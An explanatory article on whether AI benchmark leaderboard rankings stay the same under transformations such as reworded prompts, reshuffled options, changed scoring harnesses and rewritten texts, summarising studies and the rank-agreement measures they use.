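# Do AI benchmark rankings stay the same when the tasks are transformed?

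## What it means for a benchmark ranking to be invariant

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Its ranking is invariant under a change to the tasks if the models stay in the same order. The change may be as small as reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, or as large as replacing every question with a new one of the same type. Buyers use these rankings to choose models, so it matters whether the order reflects differences between the models or just how the test was written.

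### Benchmarks, items and harnesses

An item is a single question or task instance in a benchmark. MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, has 14,042 items across 57 subjects, all multiple-choice with four options. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. A benchmark suite combines several tasks or whole benchmarks, and an aggregation rule, most often a plain average, turns the results into one ranking. A leaderboard is the published list of models in that order. The meaning of "benchmark" varies. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI testing bodies, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and notes that others call this a benchmark.

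A harness is the code and settings that present a benchmark's items to a model and turn the model's output into a score. According to the survey *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark harness fixes the prompt templates, the program that extracts an answer from the model's output, and the metrics, among other things. These choices can affect the score. The standard open-source harness for language models runs MMLU by showing the model a question with its four lettered options. It then compares how probable the model makes each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and counts the most probable letter as the answer, so the model doesn't write anything.

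*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) describes two other common methods. Hybrid scoring keeps the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the options' full text, adjusted for length. Cloze scoring shows the model the question with only one option at a time and selects the option whose text is most probable after the same adjustment. All of these methods are defensible ways to mark a multiple-choice test, but they won't necessarily give the same marks. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), by the harness's developers, lists models' sensitivity to the evaluation setup among the field's standing problems.

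### Three levels of invariance

A transformation is a specified change to a task, to the way a harness presents or scores it, or to the make-up of the suite. It is meaning-preserving if it changes neither what the item asks nor the correct answer. Rewriting "√x ≥ 0" as "0 ≤ √x" is a clear example. It comes from Thomas and Thomas's *FormInv* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models handle reworded mathematics consistently.

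Somebody who calls a benchmark "robust" to a transformation may be making any of three claims:

- Each answer stays the same. If the options have moved, this means the same content, whatever letter it now carries.
- Each score stays the same (score invariance). With sᵢ for model i's score before the change and sᵢ′ for its score after, sᵢ′ = sᵢ for every model.
- The ranking stays the same (ranking invariance). For every pair of models, sᵢ′ > sⱼ′ exactly when sᵢ > sⱼ.

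If the items and scoring rule are fixed and a meaning-preserving change leaves every model's answers the same, their scores stay the same, and so does their ranking. But a ranking can also stay the same when scores change, and a score can stay the same when answers change, as when a model flips ten answers from right to wrong and another ten from wrong to right. Thomas and Thomas looked at 43 theorems that all the models in their comparison judged correctly in the original wording, so accuracy on that wording was identical by construction. Equivalent rewordings flipped Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 41.9% of the theorems and DeepSeek V3's on 4.7%. A model can also be perfectly invariant and wrong, if it gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question.

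Some invented numbers show how scores and rankings come apart.

| Model | Original score | Every model loses ten points | Uneven losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| B | 78 | 68 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 55 |

A benchmark ranking is invariant if the models stay in the same order when the tasks are transformed, even if their scores change. If every model loses ten points, for example, the ranking stays the same. But if model A leads model B by less than three points, and A loses six points while B loses three, B overtakes A even though both lost fewer than ten. Two models swap places when the leader's score falls further than the other's by more than its original lead. A large drop in scores can therefore leave the ranking unchanged, while a small one can change it if the models' scores were close.

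Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) reported a well-known practical counterpart to the uniform case in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They assembled a new set of test photographs for ImageNet, the leading image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, draws on results like this to argue that rankings, not accuracy figures, are the chief scientific product of benchmarks. If that is right, ranking invariance is the level of invariance that matters most, though a hospital or bank still needs the scores if it has to know how often a model will be wrong.

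### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Rankings of many models rarely match perfectly, so researchers need a measure of how closely they agree. The usual one is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models and ask whether the two rankings put that pair in the same order. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in opposite order and n models,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. In the table's last column, the order is B, A, C instead of A, B, C. Only the pair A–B has switched, so C = 2, D = 1 and τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

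A second convention measures distance by counting the pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, so 0 means the same ranking and larger numbers mean more disagreement. For the same swap in a ranking of three, *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) gives both a distance of 1 and a coefficient of 1/3. Many studies divide the distance by the number of pairs to get a value d between 0 and 1, where τ = 1 − 2d. In this example d and τ are both 1/3 by coincidence, which makes the two conventions easy to confuse. Alzahrani and colleagues use another scale, (τ + 1)/2, on which 1 is full agreement and 0 is full reversal.

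| | Same order | One neighbouring pair of three swapped | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient τ | 1 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Distance, divided by number of pairs | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Rescaled coefficient (Alzahrani and colleagues) | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

How much a swap changes tau depends on the number of models. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three models lowers tau by about 0.67, while the same swap among twenty models, which make 190 pairs, lowers it by about 0.01. Tau also weights swaps at the top and bottom equally, though a buyer who wants the best model cares mainly about the top. Some studies instead use Spearman's rank correlation, which is based on how many places each model moves, or Kendall's W, which compares more than two rankings at once on a scale from 0 to 1.

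Chance can also reorder models. If a model would get 75% of all questions of some type right, its score on a random 100 of them can easily be eight points higher or lower. On a test as long as MMLU, the corresponding margin is under one point. B's one-point lead over A would mean very little on the 100-question test. NAAIMES points out that a model's outputs vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from its choice of words, so repeating a test adds further noise. Measuring how much the ranking changes when the original test is simply rerun helps show whether a transformation caused a reordering.

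### Four kinds of transformation

Changes of presentation alter a question's wording, the order of its options or the format of its answer without changing the problem. For example, Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options of MMLU questions. Even shuffling can break a question, because an option that reads "all of the above" stops making sense when it is no longer last. For part of their work, they therefore first went through the questions of three subjects by hand. It is harder to check that a longer rewording leaves the problem unchanged.

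A benchmark's designers can also draw new instances of the same problem, such as a word problem with new numbers, or the photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered from the original source by the original procedure. This does not strictly preserve meaning, because new numbers usually change the correct answer, but the method for making items stays the same. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a ranking changes with every new draw of items, it reflected only benchmark accuracy.

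A suite's composition and weighting can change without any change to its items. Such changes include copying a task, adding models to the comparison, and leaving in items with noisy labels, meaning that the official answer is sometimes wrong. Suppose model A scores 90 on a coding task and 60 on a translation task, while model B scores 70 and 78. A leads by 75 to 74 on average. If a copy of the translation task is added, A's average falls to 70 and B's rises to just over 75, so B leads, although neither model's answers have changed. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) ask that extra copies of a task or a model make no difference to the result. Plain averages lack this property, which is called redundancy invariance. They also remark that calling a ranking invariant presupposes a choice of which changes should not matter. Adding models can also reorder the existing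 ones. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) discusses ranking procedures whose results depend on the set of models being compared. This can happen when a procedure adds up each model's rank on each task, since a new model may rank between two others on one task and below both on another.

The last kind of transformation changes a model's surroundings and can leave the test item itself unchanged. One example is a change to the scaffold, a program around the model that splits up tasks, calls tools such as a web browser, or combines several model calls. This changes the system being tested. Another is a change to any signs in the input that the model is taking a test, which alters the situation it appears to be in. NAAIMES warns that such signs may shift a model's behaviour and are unlikely to be present in real use.

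### Where the idea came from

Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. They use the term parallel forms for two versions of an exam matched so closely that a candidate's result should not depend on which one the candidate takes. Measurement invariance requires that a test measure the same thing in different groups of people. A question violates this requirement, and shows differential item functioning, when people of equal ability but from different groups have unequal chances of answering it correctly. Thomas and Thomas build on all of these ideas, but they hold the model fixed and vary the question, whereas work on differential item functioning compares groups of people on one question.

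Software engineers have a similar idea, called metamorphic testing. For many programs, nobody knows the correct output in advance, but a tester may know how two outputs should be related. For example, if no roads are one-way, a route planner should find the same shortest distance between two towns in both directions. If the distances differ, the program has a fault, even if the tester doesn't know the true distance.

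*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language processing with CheckList, a procedure and software tool for testing what a model can do. In its invariance test, the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the correct label and checks whether the prediction stays the same. One such test replaced place names in tweets to airlines, for example Cuba with Canada, which should not change the sentiment. Google's commercial sentiment service failed it in 20.8% of cases. The test needs no correct labels because it compares a model's prediction only with the same model's prediction on the original input. For the same reason, it gives a failure rate for each model but does not directly show whether a leaderboard's order would change.

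### Four views of ranking invariance

Researchers disagree about whether rankings survive transformation, and also about whether they should.

- Some regard leaderboard order as largely a product of arbitrary test settings, and can point to *Brittlebench* (2026), in which a single change to the prompt altered the order of six openly downloadable models in 63% of cases.
- Others hold that scores move while the order mostly stays, as it did in *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values on which twenty models kept broadly the same order through changes of assigned role, scenario, language and sampling temperature.
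- A more mathematical school, which includes Balduzzi and colleagues, wants to build invariance into the aggregation rule itself, so that copied tasks and models cannot tilt the result.
- Evaluators with a particular use in mind put fidelity first, meaning a close match between test conditions and the conditions in which people will use the model, and they accept that the best model for one use may not be the best for another.

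## The case that leaderboard order depends on arbitrary test settings

Anyone who runs a multiple-choice benchmark has to decide how to word the instruction, what order to list the options in, whether to label them with letters or digits, and how to turn the model's output into an answer. There is usually no single right way to do this. If one reasonable set of choices ranks model A first and another ranks model B first, there is no more reason to trust one order than the other, and a leaderboard that shows only one is misleading. This argument against leaderboards needs evidence that models swap places under settings an honest evaluator might use.

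### Reworded instructions

Most benchmarks word each task's instruction in only one way. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of changing the wording. They took ten tasks from LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and fifteen from BIG-bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo rephrased each instruction, and an annotator removed the faulty versions, leaving about 240 wordings per LMENTRY task and 175 per reasoning task. Sixteen open models did the language exercises, and the eleven largest did the reasoning problems.

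To measure agreement across so many rankings at once, they used Kendall's W. It treats each wording as a judge who ranks the models. With m wordings and n models, let Rᵢ be the sum of the ranks that model i receives, and R̄ the average of these sums. Then

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when every wording gives the same order, because the best model is always first and the worst always last, which puts the rank sums as far apart as possible. W is near 0 when the wordings disagree so much that the sums are about equal. Suppose three wordings rank three models, two of them in the order A, B, C and one in the order B, A, C. The sums are 4, 5 and 9. Their squared differences from the average of 6 are 4, 1 and 9, so W = 12 × (4 + 1 + 9)/216, or about 0.78.

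W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the language exercises and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the reasoning tasks. On 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found at least one pair of wordings with a negative tau, which means that the two wordings ranked more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order. In one reasoning task, the model T0pp came first under one wording and ninth under another, though this is an extreme case, chosen because that pair of wordings had the lowest agreement. Very small edits could also move models in opposite directions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

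Some of this disagreement is noise, since each wording was tried on only 100 examples, but a significance test found that the wording made a real difference on 21 of the 25 tasks. It is less clear whether the models misunderstood the reworded instructions or only answered in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. For the reasoning tasks, an answer had to match the official one character for character. The models were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and are now old. However, a smaller test of four OpenAI models of the time showed the same sensitivity. Replacing a comma with a colon in a question about rhymes raised text-davinci-002's score from 8% to 85%.

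Even when models are tested on many wordings, their order depends on how the results are combined. On LMENTRY's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first at 74% when each model was judged on its best wording, but they scored 17% and 15% when averaged over all wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best-wording score for a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product, and the average for a company that wants to describe a new model in general.

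### Option order and labels

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice test can also change the ranking. When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, the new ranking of eleven models had a tau of only about 0.13 with the old one, and Yi-6b fell from third to ninth. The models scored between 24% and 45% on these subjects after the shuffle, where guessing gives 25%, so many of them were close together to begin with. The ranking changed partly because models favour certain answer positions. On the full test, Llama2-7b scored 66% when the correct answer was always option A and 23% when it was always option D. Other models favoured other positions, so any uneven spread of correct answers across the four positions helps some models and hurts others.

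Rankings also depend on the answer labels. Replacing A, B, C and D with unusual symbols gave taus of about 0.38 and 0.47. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing letters with numbers completely reversed the order of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that the punctuation between options also matters in tests with images.

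Not every change had such effects. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject's name from the instruction, or ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", tau stayed above 0.8. This seems to conflict with the results on reworded instructions. One likely reason for the difference is that Alzahrani and colleagues' harness compares the probabilities of the four letters, so a model can't lose marks for a badly formatted answer.

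### The fragility grid

These studies measured how far whole rankings moved. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, examined individual questions to find which ones caused the movement. Twelve open models from four families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 harness settings. The questions came from ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

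The 26 settings differ in the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method, and none was designed to make models answer wrongly. Six orders and four formats combine to make 24 settings in which the model writes an answer and a program looks for a letter or digit in it. Three of the formats label the options with letters and full stops, letters in parentheses, or digits, and the fourth uses letters with a longer instruction. The other two settings use cloze scoring, in which the model writes nothing and the harness compares the probabilities of the options' texts without listing the options in the prompt. Parupudi chose the setting with plain letters, the original order and written answers as the reference that defines the leaderboard.

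An item is robust for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 settings or wrong under all 26, and fragile otherwise. Very few items are robust by this standard. On average, 85% of the answers a model got right under the reference setting were wrong under at least one other, and no model answered more than 21.5% of the items correctly under all 26. Google's gemma4-31b, which leads the reference leaderboard, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the setting. The average tau between the reference ranking and the other 25 was 0.42, so a typical change of setting reversed the order of about 29% of model pairs.

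The winner changed too.

| Settings | Winner | Winner's score | Lead, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops (6) | gemma4-31b in all | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses (6) | gemma4-31b in all | 81–82% | 187–240 |
| Digits (6) | qwen3-14b in all | 60–63% | 91–292 |
| Letters with a longer instruction (6) | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 74–75% | 7–27 |
| Probability of the option's text (2) | llama3.3-70b in 1, mixtral-8x7b in 1 | 61% | 1 and 3 |

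Four models therefore placed first in at least one of the 26 settings. Two of them won 24 settings between them, mostly with comfortable leads. The other two won once each, one by a single item and the other by three, and mixtral-8x7b lost its win when TruthfulQA was left out. Replacing letters with digits changed the winner from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b under every order of the options. The margins were large, so this finding holds despite any doubt about close results.

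The study's main claim is that the leads between neighbouring models on the leaderboard come mostly from fragile items, meaning those that are not robust for both models. A lead is the number of items that only the higher-ranked model gets right, minus the number that only the lower-ranked model gets right. Under the reference setting, gemma4-31b leads llama3.3-70b by 176 items. Only 75 items are robust for both models, and these contribute one item to the lead, so the fragile share is 175/176, or 99.4%. One of the eleven neighbouring pairs was tied from the start. Across the other ten, fragile items account for 95.7% of the lead on average. On the items robust for both models, five of the eleven pairs gave identical results, four differed on a single item, and two had differences that cancelled out.

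Parupudi counts items that a model always gets wrong as robust, so uniformly hard items are already in the stable group. This answers a possible objection from defenders of leaderboards, that fragile items are simply the hard ones and that hard items ought to decide which good model ranks higher. The conclusion is only that the items neighbouring models answer stably don't establish which of them is better, and the models may still differ in capability.

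### Why neighbours tie on the stable items

That conclusion depends heavily on requiring agreement across all 26 settings, and this requirement may produce ties by itself. An item counts as fragile for a model that gets it right in 25 settings and wrong in one, just as it does for a model that gets it right in 13 and wrong in 13. Two models can differ on a jointly robust item only if one gets it right in all 26 settings and the other gets it wrong in all 26.

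Suppose that, under each setting, model A has a 95% chance of getting an item right and model B has a 95% chance of getting it wrong. A is clearly better on this item. But if the settings acted independently, the chance that A was always right and B always wrong, so that the item passed the filter, would be 0.95^52, or about 7%. An easy item that both models had a 99.9% chance of getting right under each setting would have a 95% chance of passing. Real settings are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. The filter tends to keep items on which the two models agree and remove those on which they differ, whether or not the leaderboard is sound.

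It also leaves only 72 to 336 items per pair. If gemma4-31b's lead of 4.8 percentage points held on its 75 jointly robust items, it would be ahead by three or four items instead of one, and that difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. Parupudi acknowledges that the sets are small and that a narrower grid, which would leave more robust items, might separate some of the pairs.

The grid's results suggest that a tie on robust items doesn't make an order arbitrary. Mixtral-8x7b leads llama3.2-3b by about 300 items under the reference setting and stays ahead under all 26 settings. Yet the two tie on their 230 jointly robust items, so this pair counts among the ten whose order the harness supposedly manufactured. The ten also include qwen3-32b and qwen3-4b, although qwen3-32b wins in 25 of the 26 settings. Counting how often a pair reverses is a more direct test, and the results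 are mixed. Gemma4-12b leads qwen3-14b by only about three items under the reference setting and loses to it in 21 of 26. Llama3.1-8b and mixtral-8x7b, with a gap of 1.3 percentage points, swap places in 19. The pairs that keep their order in nearly every setting start with gaps of five to eight points, though some other pairs with gaps of about five points reverse in eight to twelve settings. The grid therefore gives good reason to distrust the order of models with close scores, but less reason when the gap is larger.

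### How much comes from the scoring method

Of the three axes, the scoring method affected results the most. Parupudi varied one axis at a time, holding the other two at the reference, and measured the share of all items that a model answered correctly under every variant. On average, this share was 60% for the order of the options, 40% for the prompt format and 31% for the scoring method, even though option order had six variants and scoring had only three. An evaluator who fixes the order of the options but doesn't report the scoring method therefore omits the setting with the larger effect.

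However, the scoring axis mixes two changes, because the two probability settings change how the answer is read and also hide the options. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the two. The study turned each option of 88,910 multiple-choice questions into a full statement and checked whether 95 models assigned the highest probability to the true statement. This measure rose only slowly with model size, while accuracy on written answers rose steeply. In a control with 51 models, probability scoring with the question and options in view followed the same steep pattern as written answers. The statements differ from the grid's bare questions, but the result suggests that hiding the options matters more than reading probabilities. A test on which larger models gain little will tend to shrink the lead of the strongest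 ones, which could partly explain why mixtral-8x7b, eleventh under the reference setting, could compete for first place.

Including such settings in the grid is a matter of judgement. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) deliberately uses probability scoring for chat models, because no parser can misread the answer and repeated runs give the same score. Conventions differ even for a single benchmark. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes scoring the letters A to D as standard for both MMLU and ARC, whereas Alzahrani and colleagues take scoring without visible options as the baseline for ARC. But people who use a chat model read what it writes, and few would choose a model by the probabilities it gives to answers it was never shown as options. Parupudi accepts that a reader might drop these two settings and says the effect would then be smaller.

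Most of the disagreement about order arises among settings in which the models write their answers, so it would remain if the two probability settings were left out. Without them, two models would ever come first instead of four. Gemma4-31b's scores would still span at least 36 points, because its best is 88.6% and in one of the digit settings it finished below a runner-up with 52.5%. The average tau would rise from 0.42 to no more than about 0.47, even if both probability settings had the lowest of the 25 values, −0.09.

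It is still unclear whether the models didn't know the answers or didn't give them in the expected form. The grid cut answers off after eight tokens (short pieces of text) and marked any answer without a recognisable letter or digit as wrong. Every model did much worse with digits than the best ones did with letters, which would be odd if the scores measured only what a model knows. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work. Hua and colleagues offer some evidence that scoring answers differently would make rankings more stable. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between twelve prompt formats was 0.30 with probability scoring and 0.92 when another language model judged the written answers. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions, the same change raised it only from 0.15 to 0.50. Unsuitable scoring may therefore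 explain much of the instability on easier questions, but considerable instability remains on hard ones, where such small models have similar scores.

### Fragile items in shortened benchmarks

Running thousands of questions is expensive, so some evaluators select a hundred or so that reproduce the full ranking. They often favour the most discriminating questions, which strong models tend to get right and weak models tend to get wrong. Parupudi measured discrimination as the correlation, across the twelve models, between getting a question right and overall accuracy. On average, each of the 100 most discriminating questions was fragile for 96% of the models, compared with 85% for all questions.

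This method of selection drops items that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, because they don't help rank the models. Many of the most stable items are among those dropped. The remaining items lie near the limit of what some of the models can do, so a change of label or option order is more likely to change a model's answer. A short test built this way may match the full ranking under the harness its designers used but not under another.

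The overall correlation between discrimination and fragility is modest, at 0.28, so either one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. Shortening the benchmark also does more harm than the method of selecting items. Four models reached first place under some setting on the full set, compared with an average of 5.1 with 100 randomly chosen items and 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating items. That last set isn't well defined, because with only twelve models many items have the same discrimination, and 64 of the 100 places had to be filled at random from tied items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that item statistics estimated from few models can be unstable and distort the rankings that short tests produce. It advises evaluators to collect more results or keep the full benchmark if the ranking changes between groups of models or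 small subsets of items.

### Reordering without multiple choice

Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, found that rankings also change among embedding models, which are tested without multiple-choice questions or answer parsers. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use these lists to match queries with documents. Frank and Afli had a language model rewrite the texts of existing benchmarks in eight ways and compared each model's results before and after. They tested eleven models on 19 English datasets and nine on 13 multilingual ones.

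Within each dataset, the rankings before and after rewriting had an average tau of 0.555 in English and 0.761 in the multilingual data. With eleven models, the English figure means that roughly 12 of 55 pairs changed order. On the English average, NV-Embed-v2 dropped from first place to fourth, and F2LLM-v2-4B moved into first. Because the rewriting involves chance, Frank and Afli ran it three times and compared the runs. The taus between runs averaged 0.907 in English and 0.941 in the multilingual data, so chance would account for only two or three of the 12 reversed pairs in English. This check makes their result more convincing than a count of rank changes alone. But the taus are averages over single datasets, and the order on a leaderboard that averages many datasets may change less than the order within each one.

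How far this supports the case against leaderboards depends on whether the rewritten texts still pose the same problem.

| Transformation | Tau, English | Tau, multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language and back | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Switch between formal and informal style | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Summary | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Expansion, then summary | 0.52 | 0.59 |
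| Expansion | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Translation, all texts into one language | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Translation, each text into a random language | 0.37 | 0.65 |

The first three come closest to preserving meaning and also preserve the ranking best, with a combined tau of 0.74 in English and 0.82 in the multilingual data. Human raters gave their English versions about 4 out of 5 for making the intended change while keeping the meaning. Frank and Afli also asked people to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5, before and after paraphrasing. The ratings changed by 0.65 points on average. This doesn't clearly show that paraphrasing altered the meaning, because ratings of the original pairs differed from the benchmark's official labels by more, 0.79 points.

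One sentence about a man playing a guitar was expanded into a paragraph with sunlight, dust motes and possible plans for a concert. Raters accepted this because the instructions asked only whether the original core meaning was still there, but two sentences expanded with different invented details may be less alike than the originals. A summary can also lose information.

Translation preserves the meaning of each text but changes what the test measures. Several of the models were built only for English, so they fall in the ranking because the test now requires languages they weren't designed to handle. Translating each text into a different random language also turns a test of similarity within one language into a test of matching across languages. Frank and Afli acknowledge this and advise leaving out the translations if a model will only be used on English text.

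They kept the instruction given to each embedding model fixed, so they did not test how changing it affects the ranking. Contributors to the main embedding leaderboard may choose their own prompts, and *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that the ranks changed when one model used its best prompt and the others kept their default. A developer could cause this unintentionally by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

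## The case that model order mostly holds

Defenders of leaderboards argue that models which clearly differ in ability keep their order when tasks are transformed. Much of the evidence against leaderboards comes from models with similar scores, or from scoring programs that may have parsed answers incorrectly. When researchers reword the questions and test a wide range of models, scores usually fall, but most models stay near their original ranks. Some defenders go further and argue that the way a task is presented stops affecting models once they have mastered it.

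### Paraphrased questions

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. GPT-4o mini paraphrased each question five times, but the answer options kept their wording and order. Thirty-four models, all but one of them open, answered every version.

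On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of a question only 70–85% of the time, depending on the benchmark. To see how this affected scores, Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 variants of each benchmark by randomly choosing one of the six wordings for each question. They compared each model's original score with the middle half of its 1,000 new scores. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models originally scored above this range, so the paraphrases lowered their scores. Five scored within the range and one scored below it.

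The order changed much less. On all six benchmarks, the tau between the ranking by original score and the ranking by median score across the variants was above 0.9. With 34 models, that means at most about 28 of the 561 pairs of models changed order on each benchmark.

Two features of the study made a stable order more likely. It took the median over 1,000 random mixtures, which evens out the effect of any single paraphrase, whereas a real leaderboard uses one wording. The models also ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and the six weakest scored about as well as guessing, which made many pairs unlikely to swap places.

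*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) avoided the averaging by comparing each original benchmark with one reworded version at a time. It tested 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD (finding answers in Wikipedia passages) and AMEGA (writing answers to clinical questions). One version replaced words with synonyms, and another changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

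| Benchmark | Tau, synonyms | Tau, sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points on average but hardly changed the order of the models, because the strong ones lost similar amounts. The eight models that had scored 80% or more each lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. Damage to the questions may explain part of this shared loss. In one item about Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, became "Ladder of necessities". A change like that can make a question harder for every model without favouring any of them.

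Kostić and colleagues conclude from the other two benchmarks that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. But a tau of 0.87 among 23 models means only about 16 of the 253 pairs of models changed order. The scores were also closer together, at least on AMEGA, where 15 of the 23 models scored between 34 and 40 out of 50.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that most changes in rank occurred in the middle of its ranking. It tested fifteen models with three prompts, ranging from generic to specific. On one measure of how closely an answer matches a reference text, the specific prompt raised the average score by 0.028, while the spread between models was 0.121. Tau between prompts averaged 0.68 for the overall score. Scores in the middle were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places, but the top and bottom groups stayed separate under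 all three prompts.

### Marking answers by their meaning

Some changes in model rankings disappear when evaluators mark answers better. Hua and colleagues' rankings on ARC-Challenge became much more stable when a language model judged the answers, and they found that a well-designed program could do as well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave an average rank correlation of 0.96 between prompts, the same as the judge. When people marked a sample of answers from all six benchmarks, the answers to 73% of the questions were either all right or all wrong across the twelve prompts.

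The correlation also depends on which models are compared. On GPQA Diamond, the average correlation under the judge rose from 0.50 for four small open models to 0.90 when three commercial models were added and the questions stayed the same. The most likely explanation is that the commercial models, which were clearly stronger on ARC-Challenge, widened the range of ability, which made the order easier to reproduce.

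However, the judge is also part of the harness, and evaluators can word its instructions in many ways. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested five wordings on answers from four models. When the judge marked SQuAD answers for correctness, the average tau between the rankings was only 0.18, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. The effect varied greatly by task. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers tau by 0.33, and each ranking was based on just 100 answers per task, so small differences in score may account for much of the disagreement.

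### Does consistency come with mastery?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model's sensitivity to presentation depends mainly on how hard it finds the task. On this view, a question that is easy enough stays easy however it is presented. Instability on a benchmark would then be temporary, and researchers would see so much of it because they mostly study hard tasks.

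One experiment tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) to answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each item was tested under 24 combinations of two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and three levels of noise, such as random characters around the prompt. An item counted as consistent only if the model gave the same answer, right or wrong, under all 24. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in the share of consistent items. On IMDB, where accuracy was 95–97%, models answered 81–94% of the items consistently.

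A very accurate model can't be very inconsistent, so accuracy and consistency are linked partly by arithmetic. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore compared their results with a random baseline. If a model had an independent chance p of answering an item correctly under each of the 24 settings, it would be right every time with probability p²⁴. This is about 48% for p = 0.97 and less than 1% for p = 0.80. The models were far more consistent than this baseline, by an average of 63 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

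This baseline is easy to beat, though, because it treats every item as equally hard. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of a set of yes/no questions and guesses afresh each time on the rest. Its accuracy is 95% and its consistency about 90%, while the baseline is only 29%. Yet there is nothing steady about its answers to the questions it doesn't know. More generally, if a model knows a share k of the answers and otherwise guesses among g options, its accuracy is

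a = k + (1 − k)/g

and its consistency is about k. For a given number of options, consistency then rises in a straight line with accuracy. A strong correlation is therefore what one would expect from almost any test that mixes known and unknown items. The experiment supports the claim that models answer consistently when they know the answer. It doesn't establish that mastering most of a task makes a model steadier on the remainder.

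Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. Thomas and Thomas's results on reworded theorems also suggest this. Their conditional inconsistency rate counts changed answers only among items first answered correctly, which removes much of the arithmetic link between accuracy and consistency.

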